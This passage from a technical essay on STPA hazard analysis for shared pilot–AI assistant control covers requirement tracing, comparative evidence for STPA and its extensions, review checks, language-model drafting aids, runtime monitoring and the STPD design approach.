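The argument about software is strong when a missing requirement causes an accident. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its requirements, so a failure rate for it would have meant little. For human operators, *Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2014) argues that the label "human error" explains little about an accident and does not help engineers improve the design. For example, engineers could not learn from a probability of 0.03 for a missed action that a chart was covering the message.

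Another of the presentation's arguments is weaker. Its author reports that every accident they had seen had a risk assessment showing that it could not happen, but an investigator rarely sees the assessments for systems that never had an accident.

Some probabilities are also worth measuring because they can help with design choices, such as which of two displays to use. Engineers could test the illustrative assistant on 1,000 mid-flight descents and count the errors, or measure how often pilots in a simulator miss a handover message. These figures would apply only to the test conditions, and the total risk of a new cockpit would still depend on scenarios that nobody had tested or imagined.

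Analysts can also rank scenarios without guessing at likelihood. Dro Gregorian and Sam Yoo's *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis in MIT's list of work on STAMP, proposes a risk matrix that replaces likelihood with the effectiveness of the mitigations. In the illustrative cockpit, a scenario that an interlock makes impossible would rank low, and an equally severe one that is prevented only if the pilot notices a message would rank high. Judging effectiveness still takes expertise, but engineers can inspect an interlock even when the event it prevents has never happened and there is no data on its frequency.

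The two approaches can also be used together. In 2021, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who had taken part in workshops on STPA, and a forum on how it relates to probabilistic assessment, judged it a suitable complement to the agency's existing work. For a team short of time, a sensible compromise is to use rankings to choose what to analyse next, but not to delete low-ranked scenarios, and to use probabilities only where measurements support them.

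### Tracing requirements to design decisions

Designers who inherit a few hundred requirements need to know why each one is there. Kopeikin addresses this with a structure derived from Intent Specification, a format in which each level of a system's description gives the reasons for the level below. An engineer can read upwards to see why something exists and downwards to see how the design achieves it. STPA-Teaming's links between scenarios and design decisions fit into this structure.

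The trace for the first cockpit requirement might look like this:

| Entry | Content (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The aircraft comes too close to other traffic |
| Design decision | A software rule may return the descent to the pilot when workload drops |
| Unsafe combination | Neither the pilot nor the assistant starts a descent that is due |
| Loss scenario | The rule returns the descent 30 seconds before it is due, while the pilot is on the radio |
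| Requirement | No handover by the assistant or a software rule in the last 60 seconds, unless the assistant can no longer perform the descent |

This requirement depends partly on the decision to let software reassign the descent. If the designers removed the software rule and let only the pilot reassign the descent, they could drop the ban on late handovers by software, but they would still need the part about a failing assistant. The requirement to leave the level before the crossing point would remain either way, because it follows from the hazard alone. Without the trace from each requirement to its source, an engineer might keep a restriction that is no longer needed or delete one that still matters.

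Kopeikin illustrates the approach on one case, a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Keeping the links accurate through years of changes would take discipline, and a single case study cannot show whether a large project would manage it. But the links can be useful before the design is final. If a dozen requirements trace back to the software rule, the designers can weigh them against the workload the rule saves, and may decide that the pilot should ask for the descent back instead.

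## Does the method find more failures? The evidence

STPA takes time, and the extensions for changing roles take more. Teams that do the extra work expect to find dangers they would otherwise have missed. This assumes that STPA finds more than older methods do, and that extensions such as STPA-Teaming find more than plain STPA. These claims need separate evidence. Researchers have tested the first claim several times, mostly on a small scale, but have hardly tested the second.

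Three older methods appear often in these comparisons. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures and conditions that could produce it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team considers how each part of a design could deviate from what the designers intended.

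### Who writes the longest list

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Every group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, applying each to a different system: train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. The groups had two hours of training in each technique and two hours to apply it. At the end of each session, the group agreed on one list of software safety requirements.

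| Technique | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA's lead in the share of requirements was statistically significant (p = 0.021 against FMEA and 0.001 against fault trees). Five of the students had already studied fault trees or FMEA, which should have helped those techniques if it had any effect. The students rated all three techniques about equally easy to use.

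Part of the STPA groups' lead comes from their working longer. Their average share was 36 per cent larger than the FMEA groups', but they spent 23 per cent more time, so their lead per minute was only about 10 per cent. However, they nearly filled the two-hour session and might have found more if it had been longer.

The measure itself is a bigger problem. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call each technique's share of the requirements "recall", which normally means the proportion of the real items that a search finds. Nobody had a list of the real requirements, so they divided by the total number the groups had reported. The three averages add up to exactly 100 per cent, which can happen only if no two techniques produced the same requirement or if the researchers counted duplicates separately. Either way, the figure measures the length of one technique's list relative to the others, and a trivial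 or mistaken requirement raises it as much as an important one. The share of types covered is a better guide because ten variations on one requirement don't raise it, and on that measure STPA was only slightly ahead of FMEA. Both measures rest on nine group reports, three for each technique.

Counts are even harder to compare when the methods produce different kinds of output. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 hazard analyses, of which 75 per cent used FMEA and 10 per cent used STPA. One of them (Pawlicki and colleagues, 2016) applied both methods to stereotactic radiosurgery, which aims radiation very precisely at a small target. The FMEA produced 132 failure modes, and the STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios. STPA therefore found fewer items than FMEA if the reader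 counts unsafe control actions, but more than three times as many if the reader counts causal scenarios.

The FMEA studies of radiosurgery in the same review list between 99 and 409 failure modes, so the length of a list can vary widely even within one method. Some of that range must come from differences between clinics, but some probably comes from how finely each team divided its work. A difference of a few dozen entries between two methods, each used by a single team, is therefore weak evidence that one finds more failures.

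### Different kinds of hazard

Supporters of STPA usually claim, more specifically, that it finds dangers involving software, people and interactions that older methods overlook. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, examined this claim using a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. One of the researchers had already analysed the system with STPA for an earlier paper. A colleague with 20 years' experience in industry then applied FMEA without having seen the STPA results. By their own rough estimate, the two analyses took about the same time.

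STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, for a total of 30 different hazards. The paper's summary reports that 13 were found by both methods, 9 only by STPA and 8 only by FMEA. However, its detailed matching of the two lists shows 11 found only by STPA. The numbers differ because two STPA hazards each correspond to two narrower FMEA hazards, so the overlap is 13 FMEA hazards but only 11 STPA hazards.

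The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analyses missed, by a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. FMEA found 11 of STPA's 22 hazards, which suggests that it finds about half of all hazards. With the narrower entries merged, FMEA found 19, so the total would be about 38, including 8 that both analyses missed. The true number is probably higher, because a hazard that is easy for one analyst to spot tends to be easy for the other.

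Sulaman and colleagues also sorted the hazards by type. FMEA found software hazards about as readily as STPA did, although STPA's supporters had said that the traditional methods could not find them. Two of the 11 hazards that only STPA found concerned interactions between components, compared with none of the 8 that only FMEA found. STPA also gave more detailed causes, such as a signal that arrives late. Neither analysis found any hazard that the researchers classed as human error. They suggest this is because the driver has little to do in this system, so the comparison is limited evidence about systems in which an operator and an assistant share work.

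One of the differences concerns a handover. If something fails, the brake actuator has to switch from automatic to manual braking. The FMEA, the older method, listed a failure to activate the manual brake and gave it one of the highest risk scores in the analysis. The STPA had no matching hazard, though an analyst who had drawn the switch as a control action would probably have found the failure.

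An analyst can also miss hazards by drawing the system boundary too narrowly. Hoem, Veitch and Vasstein (2022), in *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel*, describe an STPA that Banda and colleagues carried out on two self-steering passenger ferries. The analysis left out the control centre on shore. All the hazards it identified came from the technical system, the weather or the passengers, even though a person on shore might have to take over the ferry.

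Hoem and colleagues used a simpler method for a similar ferry, a scenario analysis adapted from CRIOP, which the oil and gas industry developed for its control rooms. They invited 12 people, including engineers, designers and mariners, to a two-hour online workshop about a single handover. In the scenario, the ferry encounters a partly submerged log, stops and signals the operator on shore for help. The participants went through the events and considered what could go wrong and what the operator would want to do. They found missing procedures, no consistent alarm policy, no emergency plan, and a need for explanations of the software's behavior.

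No one ran an STPA of the same control centre, so Hoem and colleagues compare the methods only by argument. They think STPA takes too much time and knowledge of the system for the early design of an operator's display. They also cite a review by Zhou and colleagues of 29 hazard analysis methods for autonomous ships, in which STPA met every criterion. The criteria include whether analysts can use a method early in development, and whether it covers communication with the shore and changes in the level of autonomy. Hoem and colleagues say the scenario analysis meets at least six of them. Analysts can use such a review to rule out methods that cannot deal with handovers at all, but not to predict what a particular team will find, as the ferry analysis without a control centre shows.

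More recent work tends to combine the methods. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-armed robot that supports patients who are too weak to hold their position during a breast X-ray. They used SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer-based systems, to look for technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to look for unsafe actions in the interactions between the robot and its users. Many of the hazards arose without any equipment failing, because actions happened at the wrong time or people misread the state of the system.

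Each method had its own part of the job, so the study does not rank them. It does raise the question of where STPA's advantage comes from, because four of SHARD's five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value) closely match STPA's types of unsafe control action. An analyst who has to consider whether an action could come too late will find some timing hazards with either method.

### Flaws that came to light in service

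A good test of a hazard analysis method needs some independent evidence of which flaws matter, because finding one fatal flaw is more useful than finding fifty trivial ones. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that had such evidence. Specialists from the FAA, the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, ICAO and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the industry's standard safety process. They then compared their results with flaws discovered in operation, which neither they nor the original teams had known about beforehand. According to the report, the specialists found real flaws in design, requirements and human interaction that the original teams had overlooked.

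This is better evidence than a longer list, because the flaws were real and the participants could not have copied them from the answers. But the original teams had already missed these flaws, so the standard process could not have done well on them. A fair comparison would include flaws that the standard process had caught, to see whether STPA would miss any. The participants also knew they were evaluating a new method, which may have made them search harder than a team doing routine work.

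Most of the published findings are the participants' opinions. Everyone who answered said STPA was a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about people and automation, and more than two-thirds agreed on every question. These opinions deserve some weight because over 80 per cent of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. About 70 other FAA specialists had given similar answers in earlier years.

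Most participants also thought that STPA would have caught the problems behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes more reliably than current practice. The causes of the crashes were well known by then, which makes it easier to believe that a method would have found them. Some respondents had also missed some of the discussions about the accidents.

The people who ran the evaluation had a stake in it. Thomas is a co-author of the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors at the FAA. They acknowledge that the project was not designed to test STPA on a full certification, and that the answers are not the official positions of the agencies.

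### Accuracy and repeatability

A long list may contain many false alarms, and the same analyst might write a different list a month later. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) studied both problems in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*. They compared STPA with two other whole-system methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. Analysts using EAST-BL consider what happens when links between tasks, people and information break, while those using Net-HARMS look for risks in a network of tasks. The researchers measured reliability by checking how well the same analysts' results agreed when they repeated the work, and validity by comparing the results with a reference set.

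STPA identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. These results are a reason not to treat the longest list as the most accurate. They do not prove that the methods are equally good, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

Hulme and colleagues used signal detection theory, which sorts an analyst's judgements into four groups. A hit is a real risk that the analyst listed, and a miss is a real one that the analyst left out. A false alarm is a harmless item on the list, and a correct rejection is a harmless item that the analyst left off. The Matthews correlation coefficient is a common way to combine the four counts into one number:

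MCC = (H × C − F × M) / √[(H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)]

H stands for hits, C for correct rejections, F for false alarms and M for misses. A perfect analysis scores 1, and one no better than guessing scores 0.

Suppose that reviewers of the illustrative cockpit have drawn up 100 possible dangers, of which 40 are real and 60 are harmless. Two analysts then produce these results:

| Illustrative result | Long list | Short list |
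|---|---|---|
| Items listed | 50 | 24 |
| Hits | 30 | 22 |
| Misses | 10 | 18 |
| False alarms | 20 | 2 |
| Correct rejections | 40 | 58 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The long list contains more real dangers, but the short list scores better because nearly everything on it is real. A safety team might still prefer the long list, because checking 20 false alarms takes some hours of work, while each of the short list's 8 extra misses could lead to deaths. The coefficient gives misses and false alarms the same weight, so a study that reports it should also report the number of each.

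Poor repeatability also weakens comparisons that use one analyst per method, such as the study of the car's braking system. If one person can get noticeably different results from the same method on two occasions, some of the differences between the STPA and FMEA lists would have appeared even if both researchers had used STPA.

### Do the extensions find more than plain STPA?

The main evidence for STPA-Teaming comes from its developer, Kopeikin, who applied it to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

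It is not certain which analysis that was, but two MIT theses are candidates. Robertson's *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming* (2019) applied plain STPA to an uncrewed wingman for fighter pilots. Nancy Leveson supervised both Robertson and Kopeikin. *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems* (2022) analyzes a system in which one operator supervises several drones.

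How much the result means depends on which earlier analysis was used for comparison. Robertson was concerned with security as well as safety, including the risk that an enemy might gain access to images or communications. If the comparison was with Robertson's thesis, some of the factors may have been "missing" because Robertson was looking for something else. If it was with the 2021 paper on supervising several drones, which Kopeikin co-authored, then Kopeikin began the second analysis with detailed knowledge of the first.

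A second analysis could easily find new factors even if the extension added nothing. Suppose a system has 100 causal factors, and two equally good analysts using plain STPA each find 60 of them independently. On average, the second analyst will find 24 of the 40 that the first missed. A paper about the second analysis could truthfully report 24 new factors, although the method had not changed. The first analyst would also have found 24 factors that the second missed, but readers would not know this unless the paper compared the lists in both directions.

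The result looks even better if the second analyst reads the first list before starting. If this analyst keeps all 60 entries and adds the 24 new ones, the second list has 84 factors, 40 per cent more than the first, and the whole increase comes from taking a second look.

To judge how much STPA-Teaming adds, a reader would therefore want to know how many factors each analysis found, how serious the new ones are, whether the new analysis missed any that the old one found, and how many hours each took. The hours matter because a doctoral student who has spent years developing a method will probably apply it with more care than an engineer with a deadline.

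Harrington gives numbers for a different extension, the templates for engineers without training in human factors. The comparison covers one unsafe control action from the earlier study of home diagnostic tests, a late order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a manufacturer to correct a faulty test. That study had found six scenarios for the late order. Harrington filled in 31 prompts, judged which were realistic, and developed 11 into additional scenarios.

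Some of the new scenarios are specific enough to be useful. In one, people under pressure to get a certain result share tricks for producing it, and the FDA's understanding of how people use the test becomes outdated. In another, a doctor learns that a home test was wrong but does not report it, because no rule requires it and the doctor may not know which product the patient used.

The total of 11 is less informative than these examples. In two of the scenarios, the delay results from pressure from the federal government, and another analyst might have merged them. Harrington wrote the prompts, chose the unsafe action and decided which answers were realistic. The earlier analysts presumably had to cover the whole system, while Harrington could concentrate on one action. The comparison also involved no handovers.

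### What STPA's supporters can reply

It arguably doesn't matter who found a hazard, as long as it is real. Sulaman and colleagues describe a comparison in which Fleming and colleagues applied STPA to a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean and identified 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents. A sceptic can check each one without trusting the people who found it. This is a good argument for using STPA on that procedure and for adding it to a safety process that relies on older methods. It does not show that a team using STPA would usually do better than a second team using the older methods with the same time and budget.

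Supporters can also cite comparisons that checked what each method missed. In a study of a Japanese cargo spacecraft by Ishimatsu and colleagues, STPA found all the causes that the official fault tree analysis had found, plus others related to software and system design. This is much stronger evidence than a report of new findings alone. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA had carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA, which was one reason they did their own.

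Another reply is that comparing methods on a finished design leaves out the benefit of starting early. According to the *STPA Handbook*, analysts can begin STPA while a system is still a concept, and can find dangers that used to surface only in operation. Hoem and colleagues complain that STPA demands too much for early design, but this does not necessarily contradict the handbook, since an analysis may need little information to start and a great deal to finish. A trial could settle the matter by giving every team the same early sketch of a design.

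Supporters may also object to tests with beginners. Thomas and Van Houdt say that STPA teams typically need an experienced facilitator and have limited success without one. The students in Stuttgart had two hours of training, too little by that standard, but they still got their best results with STPA. The objection is reasonable, but it can be used to dismiss any poor result, and an FMEA specialist could say the same about FMEA. If a method works well only under an expert, a trial also has to separate what the method contributes from what the expert would have noticed without it.

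Some of the best evidence may be unpublished. The specialists in the FAA project observed that companies have little reason to show regulators the weaknesses that a new method reveals. Companies may be just as reluctant to publish an expensive STPA that found nothing, so the published evidence could make STPA look either worse or better than it is.

The most convincing argument for the extensions is based on how they work. STPA-Teaming requires the analyst to check combinations such as the illustrative double descent, while plain STPA leaves this to the analyst's initiative. The extra step very likely helps sometimes, but we need data to know how often, and whether analysts would achieve more by spending the same hours on something else.

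### A fair trial

A fair trial has to start with known flaws that are hidden from the analysts. For the illustrative cockpit, the organisers could write a detailed design and plant 20 flaws in it. Some would be ordinary failures, such as an altitude sensor that sticks. Others would be the kind that the extensions are meant to find, such as a handover that leaves nobody managing the descent for twenty seconds. The design should also contain decoys, which are apparent hazards that another part of the design already prevents. Without them, the judges would have no good way to count false alarms.

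People who plant the flaws may favour the kind their preferred method finds, so supporters of each method should contribute the same number of flaws. The organisers could also use real systems with flaws that emerged in service, as the aviation authorities did, provided they also include flaws the standard process caught.

The organisers would then assign analysts at random to plain STPA, STPA-Teaming or an older method such as HAZOP. All teams would have the same documents and the same number of hours for training and analysis. Experts in each method could train and advise their own teams, but should not judge the results. A team using STPA-Teaming must not see a plain STPA of the design beforehand.

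Judges should not know which method produced which finding. A phrase such as "unsafe control action" would reveal the method, so editors would first have to rewrite all the findings in the same plain form. The judges would then merge duplicates, decide which findings are real and rate how serious they are. The organisers should announce in advance what they will measure: the share of planted flaws each team found (with handover flaws reported separately), the number of false alarms, and the hours spent per serious finding. Some teams should repeat the analysis a few months later on a similar design, to show how stable their results are.

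The main obstacle to comparing methods is the number of teams needed. If the share of flaws found by teams using the same method has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a trial would need about 16 teams per method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points between two methods, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For a difference of 10 points, it would need about 36 teams per method. Even the smaller trial, with three methods and three people in each team, would take 144 trained analysts, which helps to explain why the published comparisons are so small.

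A smaller study would still answer the most pressing question about the extensions, which is whether their new findings come from the method or from a second look at the system. When a researcher compares an extension with an earlier analysis, a fresh analyst could repeat plain STPA on the same system for the same number of hours, without seeing either of the other lists. The researcher would then publish what each of the three analyses found and missed. For Kopeikin's aircraft, this would take one more analyst. If the repeated STPA turned up nearly as many new causal factors as STPA-Teaming had, most of STPA-Teaming's gain would be due to the second look.

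## Checking the analysis and keeping it valid in service

Someone, such as a chief engineer, a regulator or the airline that will fly the aircraft, has to decide whether a finished analysis is good enough to build on. They could have a second team repeat the analysis and compare the findings, but that is expensive, and the comparison is hard to interpret because analysts agree only weakly even with their own earlier results. It is cheaper to check whether the original team examined everything it had to and recorded its assumptions.

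### What a reviewer can check

Coverage is the easiest thing to check because the reviewer can count entries. Under its design rules, the illustrative cockpit has five permitted allocations and 14 permitted handovers between them. Each handover can be unsafe in six ways, so the record should have 84 handover entries, each containing an unsafe action or a reason why there is none. A team could list a hundred unsafe actions for the descent and still leave most of these entries blank.

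Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026, *Who Analyses the Analyser?*) built a similar check into a tool that uses language models to draft an STPA. Ordinary code creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or a justification for having none. However, in one test, eight of a model's answers broke off midway, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The tool's log shows what happened, but a reviewer who only counted entries would have taken those eight for considered judgements.

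The reviewer should also check that every unsafe combination has either a scenario or a reason for exclusion. In the cockpit's grid, 14 of the 16 combinations were unsafe, either always or in some context. The team may merge several combinations into one statement, as long as the record shows which ones it merged. A procedure that forbids the combination is a poor reason for exclusion. An interlock is a better one, but the team should have analysed the interlock too. Berger (2024) points out in *STPA Guide* that STPA can examine the safeguards themselves.

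Assumptions about the operator are harder to find, because the people who made them may not have noticed doing so. These assumptions tend to underlie numbers and remedies. The illustrative time budget allows the pilot 10 seconds to regain awareness of the situation, so the record should state the source of that figure. For each remedy that depends on the pilot, the record should also state what the pilot has to notice, know and have time to do.

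The last check is whether operators took part in the analysis. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) covers a radiotherapy machine that adjusts its beam as the patient moves. Four medical physicists experienced in hazard analysis led the work, and the hospital's own team consisted mainly of two physicists and two radiation therapists. Both teams set the aims and devised the remedies. The leading team drafted the control structure, unsafe actions and scenarios, and the hospital team reviewed them. The drafts became more realistic as the hospital staff grew more familiar with the system. A reviewer can ask for examples of what the operators changed, because if they changed nothing, they probably had no real chance to.

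### Common faults

Some faults are common enough, or easy enough to make, that a reviewer should look for them in any system with changing roles.

| Fault | How it shows in the record | Question that exposes it (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is always subordinate | Every command between the two runs from the pilot to the assistant | What happens when the assistant refuses the descent, or overrules the pilot to avoid terrain? |
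| Handovers take no time | "Nobody" is missing from the possible holders, and the transfers have no durations | Who holds the descent one second after the assistant lets go? |
| "The pilot takes over" is the remedy for everything | The same remedy appears beside dozens of scenarios | How many of these takeovers could one failure trigger? |
| Scenarios end at "human error" | The causes are words like "inattention", and the remedy is more training | Why did doing nothing seem right to the pilot? |

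The third fault is easy to miss because each takeover may look reasonable by itself. Suppose the assistant loses its traffic data. In one scenario, the pilot takes over the descent. In another, the pilot checks the route by hand, and in another, the pilot asks air traffic control about nearby aircraft. If each task takes 10 seconds and the pilot has 20, every scenario passes when checked alone, but the failure triggers all three tasks and the pilot needs 30 seconds. A reviewer can find such cases by grouping the remedies by the failure that triggers them.

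The radiotherapy study avoids the fourth fault. One of its unsafe actions is that the therapist does not provide the motion-tracking settings when loading a treatment plan. Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues list nine scenarios for this action, where a weak analysis would have stopped at forgetfulness. In one, the therapist believes that the default settings suit the patient. In another, somebody has recorded the patient's settings in the wrong place, and in a third the machine reverts to the defaults before treatment. These causes suggest remedies other than telling therapists to be more careful, such as a single fixed place for recording the settings.

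### People, hours and software

Few studies state how long a full analysis takes. The radiotherapy model had 12 subsystems and 21 control actions, which led to 108 unsafe control actions and 595 scenarios. Hindmarsh and colleagues estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 person-hours for a comparable analysis, or 20 to 25 minutes per scenario with everything else included. Their own timeline was a poor guide because they were using STPA for only the second time, learning new software, and waiting for busy hospital staff. Modelling the system and finding scenarios took the most time. Pennington and colleagues spent 54 hours on modelling alone. The radiotherapy analysis used a single control structure, so a team with 14 permitted changes to examine should expect to need more time.

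The team worked out remedies for only 61 of the 595 scenarios, chosen by how interesting the hospital staff found them. A scenario counted as interesting if existing checks did not cover it, if it was new or specific to the tracking system, or if it was hard to mitigate. The staff's answers put 440 scenarios in the "uninteresting" category, many because current practice already dealt with them. This is a sensible use of a busy department's time, but it makes the safety of those scenarios depend on existing checks, and a reviewer should ask who would notice if one lapsed.

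The team began in STAMP Workbench and switched midway to Capella, an open-source modelling program, with a custom STPA add-on that linked the parts of the analysis better. Because of these links, the team had to revisit only the connected parts after correcting the control structure. The team found dedicated software much better than a mixture of spreadsheets and text documents, although it still used those to share the work with the hospital.

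Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, found surprisingly few tools for STPA and noted that analysts commonly use Word or Excel. One of the few tools is XSTAMPP, from the University of Stuttgart, which has an extension that checks software against the results of an STPA. Raeisdanaei and colleagues' own free library stores each hazard, unsafe action and scenario as a Python object. Engineers can attach a safety responsibility to the software that fulfils it, and keep the analysis under the same version control as the code.

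### Language models as analysts' aids

Teams have an obvious reason to try language models when they have hundreds of scenarios to write, but an early trial went badly. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a communications satellite. It listed component faults, such as a malfunction of the thermal control system, instead of dangerous states of the whole satellite. It took two hours and 22 rounds of expert correction to produce two hazards, which Thomas estimated was about ten times as long as a person would take. He used plain prompts, as the proposals he had seen did, and was most concerned that the wrong answers would look reasonable to people without training.

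Later tests gave better but uneven results. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the control structure of the handbook's wheel braking system and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 78 per cent of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, 12 per cent correct but useless, and 10 per cent incorrect. They rated 98 per cent of the scenarios correct and useful, which is hard to accept. The prompt included hazards from other systems in the handbook, and the annotators passed all 22 scenarios that addressed those hazards, including one about a satellite that cannot collect scientific data because of a communication error. The first five scenarios in the paper also name only a piece of equipment that fails, without explaining how that happens.

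In *Improving System Safety in Aviation* (October 2025), Martins, da Silva and colleagues trained a small model to extract losses, hazards and constraints from documents that describe how a system will operate. Its precision was 79.7 per cent and its recall 81.1 per cent, so about one in five of the items it extracted was wrong, and it missed about one in five of the items it should have found. Of the 134 training documents, 99 were AI-generated, and real documents may be harder. For HAZOP, the older method based on deviations, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios made sense. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (2025), Kaya, Bovell and colleagues give no error rates, but they found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, did not follow up on their own earlier output,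 which is a serious weakness in a method where each step builds on the last.

Models also differ greatly in how many unsafe control actions they list. When Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on the same three systems, the averages ranged from 45 to 183 per system, though these counts do not measure accuracy. Giving the tool a list of 21 specific principles raised the share of fully safe results from 10 to 80 per cent on 20 prompts designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations or missing types of unsafe action. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference.

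Most of these tests used models that are now well behind the best available, so a team today would probably see fewer errors. But better drafts may not solve the problem that Siddique (2026) describes in *The Competence Shadow*. An engineer who starts from an AI's draft tends to look for the kinds of hazard already in it and to doubt any that it lacks. Siddique estimates that 60 to 70 per cent of the engineer's effort goes into verifying the draft, which leaves little for finding what is missing. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the whole job. Siddique's account is a theory with estimated parameters, though it draws on established research into how people rely on automation. Reviewers may also stop looking for errors as models improve, because the remaining errors will be rarer and more plausible.

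Siddique's remedy is for people and the AI to analyse the system separately and then merge their results, or for people to go first and then ask the AI what they missed. *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* proposes nearly the reverse, in which the model generates candidate hazards and scenarios from documents before the engineers build the control structure and test each candidate against it. The paper also warns that a long, fluent list can create an illusion of completeness, which seems a good reason to prefer Siddique's order. In the illustrative cockpit, the analysts could work through the 14 permitted changes first and then have a model look for gaps in the 84 entries.

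Models can also check the links between hazards and losses, a task people find tedious. Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested one on 75 hazard–loss pairs from the handbook. It found every link in the handbook and suggested some that were missing, such as the one between a bystander's exposure to radiation and physical injury. Whatever a model is used for, the record should show which entries it wrote and who verified them.

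### Assumptions to monitor

The assumptions in the record can stop being true, so before the system enters service, the team can decide what to measure for each one and what result would cause concern. If it sets the limits afterwards, people will be tempted to explain a bad result away.

| Assumption (illustrative) | What to record | What should prompt a review |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot completes a takeover of the descent within 14 seconds of the alert | Times in simulator sessions and in flight | Any time over 14 seconds, since the budget runs out at 16 |
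| The pilot enters a detour before the assistant starts a descent | Radio calls and entry times on a sample of flights | Any descent that starts before the entry |
| The assistant's confidence matches its accuracy | The share of correct descents at each level of confidence | Accuracy clearly below the stated confidence |

Some conditions need checking within seconds, so software should check them. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) describes how to design runtime monitors from the results of an STPA. A monitor can check whether an action occurs in a context that makes it unsafe. The method also simulates hazard scenarios to help design monitors at several levels of the system.

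In the illustrative cockpit, a monitor could compare each descent command with the height of the ground along the route. It would use the route the pilot had entered, so it would miss a detour agreed by radio, just as the assistant would. To catch that case, the monitor would need its own source of information, such as a data message from air traffic control. Teams that want to build monitors this way have few examples to learn from. Only one of the 31 papers in the 2023 survey by Qi and colleagues combined STPA with runtime monitoring.

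### When to reopen the analysis

Hindmarsh and colleagues found no published guidelines on how often to update an analysis. They suggest checking the control structure once a year and, if nothing has changed, confirming that the scenarios and remedies are still valid. They reason that how a controller carries out an action does not affect the analysis.

Analysts should reopen the analysis as soon as the assistant's model is updated, even if the diagram stays the same, beginning with the scenarios about the assistant's training data and confidence. Retraining can change when the assistant starts a descent, or how often it consults the pilot, without changing any arrows in the diagram. Revisiting the analysis only when the diagram changes may work when a hospital replaces a paper form with a digital one, but it does not suit a learned assistant. The developers may need to supply information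 for the new analysis, because the airline cannot observe the assistant's data or training.

Permitting one new allocation can add many entries to the analysis, because the team must examine each new change between allocations that comes with it. Suppose the designers of the illustrative cockpit give the assistant a feed of agreed detours and want to let it hold the descent while the pilot alone holds the route. This sixth allocation raises the number of permitted changes from 14 to 20. Each change has six unsafe forms, so the team has 36 new entries to fill in.

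Operators can also change the division of work without anyone approving it. Pilots who find handovers tiresome might leave the descent to the assistant on every flight. Each flight stays within the rules, so no monitor raises an alarm. But after a year the pilots have hardly managed a descent themselves, and they may need 15 seconds instead of 10 to understand the situation when they take over. Reviewers have to check the flight logs to see how rarely pilots manage the descent, and talk to the pilots to find out why.

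### Harel's case for designing for surprise

Monitoring covers only recorded assumptions. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, argues that this is a basic limit of STPA in systems that adapt. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, AI components change their behaviour, and people and machines come to interpret the situation differently. Engineers therefore cannot list every unsafe control action in advance. Harel proposes extending STPA into system-theoretic process design (STPD), which treats surprises in operation as normal and prepares the system to detect them.

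The engineers define a limited number of operational scenarios, each with its permitted actions and transitions, instead of listing everything that could go wrong. The current scenario is an explicit variable that every component refers to, and the system blocks commands that do not fit that scenario. When the scenario changes, the system enters a temporary safe mode until every component has confirmed the change. It also enters a safe mode when it cannot determine which scenario applies.

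One of Harel's examples is an incident near Kandahar in 2001, when a battery change reset a GPS unit that held the coordinates of a Taliban target. The unit returned to navigation mode and replaced the target coordinates with its own. No part was broken, but the unit's mode no longer matched the task. Requiring the unit to confirm that it was still in targeting mode could have revealed the mismatch, even if no one had listed "battery change" as a cause.

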